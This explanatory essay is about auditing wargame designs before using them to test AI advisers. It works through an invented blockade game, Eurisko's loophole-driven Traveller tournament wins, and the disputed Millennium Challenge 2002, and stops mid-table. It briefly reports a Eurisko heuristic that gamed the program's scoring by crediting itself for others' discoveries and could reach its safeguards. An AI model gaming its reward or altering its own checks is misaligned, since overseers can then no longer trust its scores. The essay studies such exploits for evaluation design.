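# Red-teaming and validating wargame designs before using them to evaluate AI

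## What a wargame is and how its design can mislead a test of AI

A wargame is a structured contest in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, and rules or referees determine the results. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and examine plans, and businesses and emergency services use them too. Researchers also use them to test AI advisers, which are systems that recommend or choose moves. The adviser takes part in the game, and researchers treat its results as evidence of its strategic judgement. The reliability of that evidence depends on the game's design. Bad advice can score well if the rules contain a loophole or the game omits something that would matter in the real crisis.

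### The parts of a wargame

A small invented game is enough to show the parts. An island, Blue, imports its food and fuel by sea, and a larger neighbour, Red, has announced a blockade. (By convention Blue is the friendly side and Red the opponent.) That opening situation is the scenario. The rest of the blockade game fits on a card:

- Blue has 12 freighters and 3 escort ships. Red has 3 warships.
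- The game lasts six turns, and each turn stands for a week. Every ship is available again at the start of each turn.
- Blue sorts the freighters into convoys of any size and may give each convoy one escort. Red looks at the convoys and sends each warship to challenge a different one.
- A convoy that meets no warship arrives. A challenged convoy without an escort turns back. If it has an escort, the players toss a coin: on heads it arrives, on tails it turns back.
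- Blue wins if 40 shiploads reach the island by the end of week six. Otherwise Red wins.

The designer wants to study one decision, how far Blue should concentrate its ships. If Blue sends twelve ships in a single convoy with one escort, each week's result depends on one coin toss, and Blue wins 34 per cent of games. If it sends three escorted convoys of four, the risk is spread over 18 tosses, of which Blue must win at least ten, and it wins 41 per cent of games. So Blue has a real choice to make, and the game is not far from balanced, meaning that players of equal skill win about equally often.

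The victory condition on the last line of the card contains nothing about avoiding a war. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) warn about unstated victory conditions in *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of the ways professional games fail. The designers leave out a goal they consider common sense, and a player then wins the game by starting a global war.

Adjudication means deciding what each move achieves. The coin makes it rigid here, meaning that fixed rules settle every result. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes the main alternatives. Under free adjudication, referees decide from their professional judgement and experience. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which a referee may modify or overrule.

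Games also differ in what they let players do. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, distinguish "quantitative" from "qualitative" games. In quantitative games, players choose among discrete kinds of move and the rules dictate the consequences. In qualitative games, players describe in words what they would do, and anything possible in real life is a valid answer. A discussion version of the blockade game would let Blue charter ships under a neutral flag, or offer Red talks, even if no rule covered those moves. A moderator would then decide what happened. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* places most games between pure discussion and pure rules.

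The same handbook reserves the word "wargame" for games with human players and classifies automated play as simulation-assisted analysis. Hogan and Brennen accept this distinction but mostly ignore it. Tests of AI advisers include both kinds, since an adviser may counsel a human player or play alone.

### Why anyone would test an adviser this way

Strategic advice is hard to test by ordinary means. A weather model's forecasts can be checked against the weather every day, but a blockade of a particular island happens at most once. Suppose the government follows its adviser, runs convoys, and gets its fuel. Nobody observes what would have happened if it had waited a month, when Red might have gone home. The tester therefore has no ground truth (an independent record of what would happen in the real situation) for checking the advice that the government did not take.

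Even the branch that people do observe is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, points out that right decisions do not guarantee success in war, because thousands of small accidents lie beyond any one commander's control. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do…”* (2024), a concept paper on what people can learn from wargames, similarly argues that when dice help settle a game's outcome, the outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was the best one. The paper suggests judging the thinking behind the decision instead, but concedes that this is difficult because two players can reach the same decision by quite different reasoning.

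A tester can replay the same week of a game with different advice, and Hogan and Brennen note that automated players can play the game many times to show a range of outcomes. That range may have little to do with what would happen in the real strait. Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to some potential links between cause and effect. NATO Allied Command Transformation likewise holds that wargames are not validation tools by themselves. An adviser's win rate in a game should be interpreted with at least as much caution.

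### Three ways a good score can mislead

If an AI adviser plays Blue in the blockade game and wins every time, it has probably found a way to exploit the rule about challenges, though it may instead be very good at strategy.

Blue's winning play is to scatter, sending out twelve "convoys" of one freighter each. Red's three warships can challenge only three of them, so at least nine arrive every week, whatever Red does and however the coins fall. By the end of week five the island has at least 45 shiploads and Blue has won. This works only because the rules let each warship challenge just one convoy per week, a limit the designer wrote with large convoys in mind. A real warship could stop two lone freighters in a day. Scattering is therefore an exploit, meaning a winning play that depends on a feature of the game with no counterpart in the situation it represents.

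Scattering is also a degenerate strategy, a way of playing that wins so reliably that it crowds out the decisions the designer built the game to study. Escorts no longer matter, and neither does anything Red does. A degenerate strategy is not always an exploit, though. If boarding and searching a freighter really did tie up a warship for a week, scattering would still ruin the game as a study of convoys, but it would be sound naval advice. The score would be the same in either case, so telling them apart requires knowledge about warships.

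It would be odd to blame the adviser for any of this. Rubel treats players trying to win as a basic assumption of wargaming. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's defence laboratory, lists discovering new tactics as one of the goals of applying AI to wargames. A program that is good at this will probably also be good at finding flaws in the rules.

Letting each warship challenge up to four convoys a week repairs the rule. Three warships can then meet all twelve freighters however Blue sorts them, so scattering fails and the adviser goes back to three escorted convoys and a 41 per cent win rate. The adviser's score can still mislead, because the game may misrepresent a real blockade. For example, the game leaves out shipowners. If real owners would keep their vessels in port from the week after Red first turned a convoy back, the adviser's plan would deliver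 40 shiploads about once in 585 attempts, since Blue would need to get every convoy through for three weeks in a row and then at least one more.

The adviser has used no trick here. The missing shipowners distort every player's score, even if the player does exactly what the designer expected. An exploit is also a point where the game departs from reality, but it inflates the score only of a player who finds it.

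Weuve and colleagues describe one common way this fault arises. Someone takes a model that was good enough for a side issue in one game and makes it central to another, as when a rough model of air combat from a logistics game is reused in a game about air combat. A blockade game that a navy wrote to teach cadets about convoys could develop the same fault if someone reused it to rank AI advisers.

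The remaining danger is an unreliable referee. Free adjudication prevents the scattering exploit, because a referee who sees twelve lone freighters can rule that the warships catch them, but it also makes the score depend on the referee. Suppose a referee's judgement replaces the coin in the example of the three escorted convoys. If the referee lets two convoys in three pass, an average of 48 shiploads will arrive, which is more than the 40 Blue needs. If the referee lets only one in three pass, the average will be 24, even though Blue's orders are the same. An adviser might also score higher by writing orders that read well, even if the plan is no better. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player" and asks them to intervene as lightly as possible.

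Referees also make mistakes. Rubel gives the example of an umpire who looks up an engagement in the wrong weapons-effects table, which undermines every later decision based on the result. He calls such defects "game artifacts" and objects to the habit of passing them off as the fog of war. That kind of confusion is part of the simulation only if the designers provided for it. By the same reasoning, nobody can defend the one-challenge rule afterwards by pointing out that warships sometimes have engine trouble.

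### Looking for the faults beforehand

A defective game can produce what Rubel calls "valid-looking garbage". Two easily confused checks, verification and validation, guard against it. The US Department of Defense (DoD), in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. The definitions cover models and simulations, but they carry over fairly easily to game designs.

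If the designer's notes allow each warship four challenges a week but a programmer types "one", the game fails verification, and anyone who compares the software with the notes can catch the error. If the notes themselves wrongly allow only one, the software matches them but the game fails validation, and only someone who knows how warships operate can catch the error. Leaving out the shipowners is also a validation fault.

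The words "intended use" matter a good deal here. The blockade game might be valid enough to teach cadets why convoys need escorts and still be useless for choosing between two AI advisers. Validation also needs something to compare the game with, which DoD calls a referent: a codified body of knowledge about the thing that the model represents. For a blockade that has never happened the referent is thin, and wargamers disagree about what validity can mean in such a case. (The UK Ministry of Defence adds to the muddle by using "validate" for a step after the game, when the organisers ask whether the event met its objectives and whether those were the right ones.)

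The usual practical check on a wargame's design is a playtest, a trial run to find faults before anyone uses the game. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants at least one complete run through every turn and mechanic, and it advises more playtesting the more rigid the rules are. Much of its guidance for playtesters is about whether the game runs, such as whether the map is readable, the turns leave enough time, and the players understand the pieces. A playtest can miss an exploit just because none of the playtesters is inclined to play that way. Naval officers who playtest the blockade game, for example, will probably sort their freighters into convoys, because that is what they would do at sea, and report that the game plays well.

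A design audit is any systematic search for faults in a game or test before it is used. Reviewers, playtesters or AI agents can carry it out. For the blockade game, one auditor might compare each rule with what real warships do. Another might use a program to look for a best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent under the rules as written. A red team is a group of people or AI agents assigned to break the design.

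That name is easily confused with Red, the opposing side in the game. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against mixing the two up and suggests using the word "team" only for the red team. In the blockade game, Red commands three warships and tries to stop the freighters within the rules. The red team looks for flaws in the rules themselves, and its members would have to play Blue to find the scattering exploit.

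An audit of a game this small can cover nearly everything. Twelve identical freighters divide into convoys in 77 ways, and one person could check them all in an afternoon. Serious games are far larger. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a player of *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*, a commercial wargame, has ten billion or more possible actions at a single move, and that one game involves around 100,000 decisions. In a discussion game, nobody can list all the moves. Auditors of such games have to guess where to look. The adviser under test searches the same space, possibly with more skill. It needs only one exploit, so the auditors must already have found every one it would find. It is unclear whether people, or a weaker AI, could do this when the adviser is a stronger AI.

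## Eurisko and the 1981 Traveller tournament: an AI finds what the designers' own analysis missed

In July 1981 a computer program called Eurisko won a wargame tournament with a fleet quite unlike the one the game's designers thought best. The designers had already used a computer to look for the strongest fleet, so the tournament was an early test of a design audit against an AI player. Douglas Lenat, then an assistant professor at Stanford University, wrote the program and took its fleet to the tournament. He describes the search, the battles and the loopholes in *EURISKO* (1983), and is fairly candid about how little the victory had to do with naval strategy.

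### The game and the designers' analysis

*Trillion Credit Squadron* was a contest of space fleets set in the science-fiction world of the role-playing game Traveller. Each entrant had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on warships. Three rulebooks, about 200 pages in all, set out the costs and trade-offs. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives two typical trade-offs. A powerful engine makes a ship faster but may need more fuel, and armour protects a ship but makes it heavier and less manoeuvrable. The publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran six knockout rounds in San Mateo, California, over the Fourth of July weekend.

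Once two fleets met, the players chose only which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve, and which enemy ships to fire at. Lenat calls most of the battles tactically trivial, because the fleet designs had already determined the result. Anyone auditing the game therefore had to ask which legal fleet was strongest.

The designers tried to answer that with linear programming, which finds the best mix of quantities when total value and total cost are both plain sums. According to Lenat, their computer runs convinced them that the optimal fleet had about 20 "behemoths". Most entrants independently reached much the same view. Their fleets had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun, many smaller energy weapons, low armour and fairly high agility.

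### How Eurisko searched

Lenat built Eurisko to make discoveries in many fields, including mathematics and chip design. It worked with concepts and with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for changing the concepts and judging the results. It could also revise the heuristics. To teach it the game, Lenat typed in 146 concepts, including armour, agility and particular kinds of gun. No one connected with the program, including Lenat, had ever played the game or watched anyone play it.

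Trying every fleet was out of the question. Lenat counts about 50 parameters per ship, about ten values for each parameter, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. On those figures a single ship has 10^50 possible designs and a full fleet has up to 10^5000, before the rules eliminate the illegal ones. (The blockade game had 77 ways to sort the freighters.) Eurisko instead worked in a loop:

1. It changed something in a fleet, such as the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discarded the result if it broke the rules.
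2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It could stop early if one side's advantage kept growing, or call a draw if nothing changed for several rounds.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and framed many possible design rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It tested these candidate rules on the records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles.
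5. It used the surviving rules to limit the changes it would try next, and began again.

Suppose the winner had thicker armour and more missiles than the loser. Either difference might explain the win, so Eurisko would need to try thick armour with few missiles, and thin armour with many. Sometimes the results were circular, with fleet A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. When that happened, Eurisko kept all the candidates at a lower rating and tried a very different fleet.

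Lenat supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships with one huge gun each, which was close to the designers' optimum. Eurisko moved away from this design, at first through random changes, but patterns soon emerged. Using more ships, making them smaller and adding armour all helped, even when the armour reduced agility. Eurisko also arrived at a general rule that the right choice was nearly always close to an extreme but not quite at it.

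Eurisko did not always identify the right cause when it learned a rule. Energy guns lost their value because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Eurisko lowered their rating from 500 to 100, but it also derived the rule that a weapon that cannot hit at one of the ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thinks this is good advice, though range was not the main problem with energy guns.

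Lenat supervised Eurisko closely. He let it run overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He splits the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, with the larger share his own. He writes that the program produced all the innovative designs but would have wasted a great deal of time on faulty rules without him, and that neither could have won alone.

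One fault was a loophole in Eurisko's own scoring, which let a heuristic earn nearly the highest possible rating while doing nothing useful. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It took a person reading the output to notice. Lenat found such exploits hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguards. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it.

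Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computing by the time Lenat wrote his paper, after the 1982 tournament, so the figure probably covers both years' fleets. Johnson says it simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. That work took roughly a month, based on *Rules and Game Conventions*, a forum thread that quotes the abstract of another article about the win and dates the work to June 1981.

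### The winning fleet

Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, out of a permitted 100, and 75 of them were of one type, which was slow and heavily armoured and carried many small missile weapons but no big gun. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 email discussion among Traveller players (Munn, Clark and colleagues), reproduces a ship-by-ship list that matches the one in the publisher's magazine. A ship of the main type weighs 11,100 tons, which is small by the standards of this game.

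Lenat describes a typical battle, against a conventional fleet of about 20 ships:

| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After exchange 1 | 81 | 15 |
| After exchange 2 | 70 | 11 |
| After exchange 4 | 46 | 1 |
| After exchange 5 | not given | 0 |

In the first exchange, most of the behemoths sank one ship each, about 15 in all, while Eurisko's whole fleet sank only five. Eurisko lost less than a sixth of its fleet, but the opponent lost a quarter, so the opponent's firepower shrank faster.

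In *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum discussion among Traveller players, Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law. For aimed fire, the law usually defines a fleet's fighting strength as the effectiveness of one ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. Each of the opponent's 20 behemoths sank an average of 15/20 of a ship in the first exchange, so the opponent's strength was 15/20 × 20², or 300. Each of Eurisko's 96 ships sank an average of only 5/96 of a ship, but the fleet's strength was 5/96 × 96², or 480. If each ship kept sinking enemies at the same average rate, the results of the second exchange would match Lenat's almost exactly. After the fourth, Eurisko would have about 56 ships against four, but Lenat reports 46 against one. He does not explain why the battle ended faster. Perhaps ships that survived the early exchanges were already damaged.

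The organisers restored the winner's fleet to its original state after every round, so a winner that lost 50 ships in one battle had them back for the next. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. Later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange. Most matches lasted two to four hours, while most of Eurisko's took a few minutes.

### The loopholes

The easiest loophole to follow concerns the crew. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the largest power of ten below the current figure. A crew of 370 fell to 100, and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough, so it had no effect. With a crew of exactly 99, the same hit would have left ten people to run the ship. (The magazine's list gives the main type a crew of 131,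 so this example may come from the 1982 fleet or from a design that Eurisko tried and dropped.)

Most of the ships also carried a single laser among their 50 or so weapon batteries. It was useless for fighting but was there to absorb damage, which Lenat attributes to a "somewhat unrealistic" scheme for distributing hits. He does not describe the scheme, but a player in the discussion by Munn and colleagues explains that when a hit destroyed a weapon, the defender chose which one. A ship could therefore lose its laser first and keep its missiles. The player suspects that all the weak extra weapons in the fleet served the same purpose.

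Eurisko found the most powerful loophole by accident. In one simulated battle, its side lost everything except a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko then made a rule of including such a ship. The ship could hardly hurt anyone, but the rules let a player withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them, and the enemy could not get past whatever remained in front. A losing player could leave the tiny ship in the line, repair the rest of the fleet behind it, and start the battle again. He could repeat this until a round went his way, so he could never really lose.

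Eurisko also looked for a counter to its own lifeboat trick, in case an opponent had found it too. It came up with a slow ship that had the best available guidance computer and one enormous accelerator. Players usually ignored the accelerator because it did nothing to thick armour, but it was very easy to aim. No opponent had a lifeboat, so the counter wasn't needed.

The repair trick decided the final, although the finalists never played the match. Lenat's opponent also had heavily armoured ships, but nothing that could hit Eurisko's tiny ship. Lenat explained what would happen if Eurisko began to lose, and his opponent did a few calculations and surrendered. Lenat's paper describes one tiny ship in the fleet, while the magazine's list has seven, but the trick works with either number.

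Lenat himself thought that Eurisko had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules" and loopholes, and perhaps little that would help a real navy. This did not bother him, because he had set out to win a tournament. His view seems right for the crew, the laser and the lifeboat, which are all exploits in the sense used here, but less obviously right for the main idea of fielding many cheap, tough ships. Pete thinks that the core of the fleet respected both the letter and the spirit of the rules and that only the lifeboat trick went "way over the line". There is little evidence to check either opinion against, because there has been no real starship combat.

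### Why the designers' model missed them

Lenat reports what the linear programming model recommended, but he doesn't reproduce the model or say why it failed. The explanation that follows is an inference from how such models work.

A linear model of this game would give each type of ship a price, p, and a value in battle, v. If x₁ is the number of ships of type 1, x₂ the number of type 2, and so on, the computer looks for the numbers that make

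v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + …

as large as possible, while p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + … stays within a trillion credits. There would be further limits of the same form, for fuel and the like. Writing the problem this way commits the modeller to two assumptions. The tenth ship of a type adds as much value as the first (proportionality), and a ship's value does not depend on what else is in the fleet (additivity).

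Proportionality fails for numbers of ships, if Lanchester's law is even roughly right. If the modeller valued ships by how many enemies they sink in an exchange, the behemoths would come out three times as strong as Eurisko's fleet, 15 to five, but they would still lose. Proportionality also fails for crews. Raising a crew from 99 to 100 gains nothing, because a hit reduces either number to ten, but adding a 101st person saves 90 others, so no fixed value per crew member can represent the effect of crew size.

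The lifeboat breaks additivity because its value depends on the rest of the fleet and on the rules. It is worth close to nothing in a fleet with no other ships to repair, or under rules that forbid repairs. With 95 damaged ships and rules that allow repairs, it is worth more than anything else in the fleet. A model that fixes each ship's value in advance will rate the lifeboat at close to nothing and never select one.

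The circular results that Eurisko had to handle are a problem for any model that gives each fleet a single score, because a fleet's strength depends partly on its opponent. If fleet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can predict all three battles, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

A modeller can add terms for steps and combinations, but only for combinations that somebody already suspects. Fifty parameters make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the lifeboat trick depends on at least three features of the rules: how agility affects hits, how the front line protects the reserve, and how repairs work. Eurisko applied the coded rules together in every simulated battle, so a combination could affect the result even if nobody had thought of it. Eurisko could then find it by chance, as it did with the lifeboat.

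The players gave the designers no warning either. Lenat thinks most of them applied principles that hold in real life, which led to the kind of fleets the designers expected. Eurisko had no common sense, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Most of the players also settled on the model's answer of about 20 big ships, which probably made that answer look more secure than it was.

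### The 1982 rules and the second win

The organisers responded by banning the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and by making other rule changes that removed most of the 1981 fleet's advantages. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. He said that in the first year, Eurisko would have needed more than a week to settle on a winning design.

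Eurisko won again in 1982, under new rules. Many of its specific design rules were now useless or illegal, but most of its general ones still held. Using the rule about going nearly to the extreme, it quickly arrived at a ship with practically no defence. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour, roughly the opposite of the 1981 fleet. It still had no large guns, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had in 1981, but the last opponent again resigned without firing a shot.

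According to Lenat, the new rules closed some loopholes and opened others. The repair ban stopped the 1981 trick, as the organisers intended. But changing a rule also changes how it interacts with all the others, so a designer who checks only that the old exploit is gone will miss the new ones.

For 1983 the organisers planned to abolish drop tanks, fuel tanks that a ship can jettison to gain speed at the risk of stranding itself after the battle. One of the players in Munn and colleagues' discussion noticed that no ship in the 1981 fleet could make an interstellar jump without drop tanks. An enemy could shoot the tanks off, withdraw to a safe distance and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This weakness did not matter in a single tournament battle but might have been fatal in a longer campaign.

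Eurisko never played under the 1983 rules. According to Lenat, the organisers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he withdrew.

*Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction of the tournaments, observes that later accounts often mix up the two fleets. This may be why people sometimes describe the 1981 winner as a swarm of fast or defenceless little boats. Some players also remember the 1982 fleet destroying its own damaged ships to keep its agility up, but Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention this. Pete has tried to work out how such a tactic could have helped, but he calls his theory speculation. Neither he nor the hobbyist could find a list of the 1982 ships.

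### How much depended on Eurisko

Accounts that use this story to show how clever Eurisko was tend to omit the fleet that came second in 1981. Lenat mentions it in half a sentence, as similar to Eurisko's but less extreme. *Note to Self* describes it as a large number of heavily armoured ships without the special ones, and suggests it would also have beaten all the conventional fleets. So at least one other entrant had found the main idea, apparently without Eurisko. The strongest evidence that Eurisko found something people had missed is the lifeboat and its counter, which no other entrant brought.

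*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, suggesting that the victory reveals more about the game than about Eurisko. On this view, any program that could simulate thousands of battles would have found a winning fleet, because battles depended almost entirely on fleet design. One commenter adds that Lenat probably won the tournament himself and used Eurisko for tedious calculations. That is hard to reconcile with Lenat's statement that the program came up with all the innovative designs, though he is the only witness.

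Rerunning Eurisko might settle the matter. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that the program's code and some files related to Traveller had been recovered. Another enthusiast has since got Eurisko running. *Eurisko lives*, a later forum post, reports that the people working on it had promised to release the Traveller material but had not yet done so.

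If the sceptics are right, the designers look worse, because a plain battle simulator and some patience would have exposed the flaw, though not everything. Players who have since analysed the 1981 fleet in *Eurisko and TCS* do not regard it as unbeatable. One argues that fighters and frigates would defeat it, which another disputes, and by one calculation two such fleets fighting each other would repair damage as fast as they inflicted it. Eurisko had found a very good reply to the fleets that people actually brought, but it had not completely audited the rules.

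Ordinary play was no substitute for a search. Conventional fleets won the two other *Trillion Credit Squadron* tournaments that *Note to Self* lists for 1981, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, and it lists no play-off between the three winners.

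## Millennium Challenge 2002: deciding whether a winning move is a flaw or a finding

Lenat admitted that Eurisko's fleets won partly through loopholes, but people still disagree about the result of Millennium Challenge 2002. In that US military exercise, a weaker opponent destroyed much of an American fleet in a computer simulation. The opponent's commander thought he had exposed a real weakness, while the organisers blamed faults in the simulation. Anyone who searches a game for winning strategies will probably face a similar dispute.

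### The exercise and the attack

Congress ordered the exercise, and US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly, along with several supporting ideas. More than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations. Some were live forces training in the United States, while computers simulated the rest of the war, which was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007.

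The most careful later account is Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), which draws on the final report and interviews with most of the senior officials. Zenko puts the cost of the exercise at $250 million. Blue, the American side, had 350 people. Red had 90, commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general. A control group managed the exercise and adjudicated. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that Red had the ability to win.

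Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper assumed an attack would follow and decided to strike first. According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Nineteen ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

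The control group then put most of the ships back in the game. This "refloating" is the best-known part of the story, but it is fairly easy to defend. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a commentary on the dispute, quotes General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who pointed out that if he died on the first day he would do nothing for the next 13, whereas reviving him would give the organisers 13 more days of experiment. The commentary accepts this, but complains that the organisers lost the lesson of the sinking. They could have restarted the game and still studied why it had stopped.

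### The case that Red found a real weakness

Van Riper (2002) gave his side in a classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon released in part in 2024. He argues that Blue had ample warning. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft in his planned strike flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue. An intelligence assessment dated 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable US ship with surface-launched and air-launched weapons at nearly the same time.

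The report also disputes the official count of losses. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships assessed the damage from the missile hits and judged the losses to be far heavier. Van Riper writes that the control group based its figure on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. If so, it let a practical decision about restarting the game determine the attack's recorded result.

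From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One message told the people running Red's simulated air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and then to switch off any that survived. Zenko writes that the control group also forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports. Later, when Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

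Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise. Pentagon officials denied that anyone had rigged it, but Zenko quotes the final report's admission that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), whose first author had been on the Red team, calls the exercise a "poster child for how not to design or run a wargame".

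### The case that the simulation sank the fleet

The organisers, including Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered in a press briefing that September. *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (Kernan and Cash, 2002) describes a system of 42 linked computer models, which the armed services had designed for their own purposes. Two faults mattered for the attack.

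One problem was the position of the ships. The live amphibious ships had to stay in narrow training lanes to avoid commercial shipping. When they entered the lanes, the software moved the simulated ships to match, which put the fleet just off the enemy's shore. Kernan said the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon, where its defences have room to work. Nobody noticed the problem until the ships were already there, and Red attacked around then.

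The other fault was in the ships' defences. The Navy's model assumed open sea with no civilians. In the crowded Gulf, the simulated ships fired on commercial traffic as soon as the operators turned on the self-defence systems, so the operators turned them off again. Van Riper had said that cruise missiles caused most of Blue's losses at sea. Kernan said that was possible, because some of the ships' normal defences were off, but he had not yet looked into it.

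Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post by a naval enthusiast, sides with the organisers and accuses Van Riper of trying to win instead of playing his part. It also reports a harsher charge from the naval analyst Stuart Slade, who claims that Red made its forces appear from nowhere and that its small boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their own missiles.

### What the record settles

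Nobody seriously disputes that Red's attack succeeded in the simulation, or that the control group reversed most of the damage and scripted much of what followed. The evidence for the two modelling faults is mainly Kernan's word. He had a reason to play down the defeat, but his account is specific and rather embarrassing to his own command, which makes it more believable. However, Naval Gazing concedes that the 752-page final report does not give these faults as the cause of the loss.

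The role of the small boats is much less clear. Canadian Naval Review's *A Stunning Revelation about its Theoretic Effectiveness*, drawing on a *New York Times* article, credits Red's swarming tactics with helping to overwhelm the fleet's defences. Yet Van Riper lists small boats among several unconventional weapons that "had minimal effects". So Slade could be right about the boats, but that would not explain the defeat, because missiles fired from the shore, ships and aircraft seem to have done most of the damage.

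Some of the artefacts favoured Blue. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more of one type of missile interceptor than would have existed in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. The organisers also let Blue's forces sail into the Gulf before the exercise began and did not let Red lay mines or attack them on the way. That spared Blue some losses, but it also put the fleet within Red's reach on the first day. It is hard to say what a simulation without these faults would have shown.

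### A test of the mechanism

The same difficulty arises in a design audit. A program that searches a game can find winning strategies, but its output doesn't show which of them are exploits. The evidence for that has to come from outside the game, and without ground truth, someone has to judge whether the strategy would work in the real world.

Van Riper faced this problem when the control group scripted the surrender of the two islands. He could think of three reasons why Red still had so many troops there. The designers might have made Red too strong, Blue's intelligence concept might have failed, or the simulation might have left Red with forces it should have lost. He did not claim to know which was right. It would have been a finding about Blue only if the concept had failed.

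At Millennium Challenge the control group made the judgement. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reports that an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. The group also had to get live troops through a landing in a 36-hour window, so it had a stake in the answer, quite apart from the familiar complaint that sponsors do not let Blue lose. A ruling is easier to check if it gives reasons for each step of the attack. A usable test goes like this:

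1. Write the winning play as a chain of steps.
2. For each step, name the mechanism that would make it work in the real situation, without mentioning the rules, the software or the exercise timetable.
3. Find the rule or modelling choice that the step depends on most, replace it with a plausible alternative, and adjudicate the step again.

If a step has a real mechanism and still works under the changed rule, it is probably an insight. If nobody can name a mechanism and the step fails once the rule changes, it is an exploit, like Eurisko's trick of giving a ship 101 crew. Classifying a step that has a real mechanism but works under only one version of the rule requires more facts.

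Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights. Neither method gave off a radio signal for Blue to intercept. However, the exercise may have let the couriers move too fast. In the comments under his post, the Naval Gazing blogger mentions a claim that Red's motorcycle messengers travelled about as fast as radio, though he does not know whether it is true.

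Suppose, then, that every message takes several hours. The opening strike still works, because Red could hand out orders days ahead and needed only a signal to begin. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), that signal was a code word in the call to prayer on government radio. The column adds that messengers suit a set-piece attack but leave a commander slow to react once the fighting starts. Using couriers was therefore a real insight for the first strike, but it might have been an exploit if Red had used them to direct a fast-moving battle.

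Van Riper wanted to use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded the mainland, but the exercise director refused. Contaminated ground is a real danger to a landing force. Kernan explained that in a war Blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed somewhere else, but the live forces could do neither in their 36 hours. The attack would have wrecked the landing, but without the timetable it might only have delayed it, so making Blue miss its slot is an exploit of the exercise's schedule.

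The delay could have mattered in an exercise about rapid operations, and it is not in itself an exploit. Its length would depend on the chemical. Kernan spoke of persistent agents, but sarin evaporates fairly quickly.

**The missile strike.** Here the test gives only part of an answer.

| Step | Real mechanism | Suspect part of the game | Result after changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red finds the ships | Lookouts can see ships in narrow waters | Training lanes pulled the fleet inshore | Unknown |
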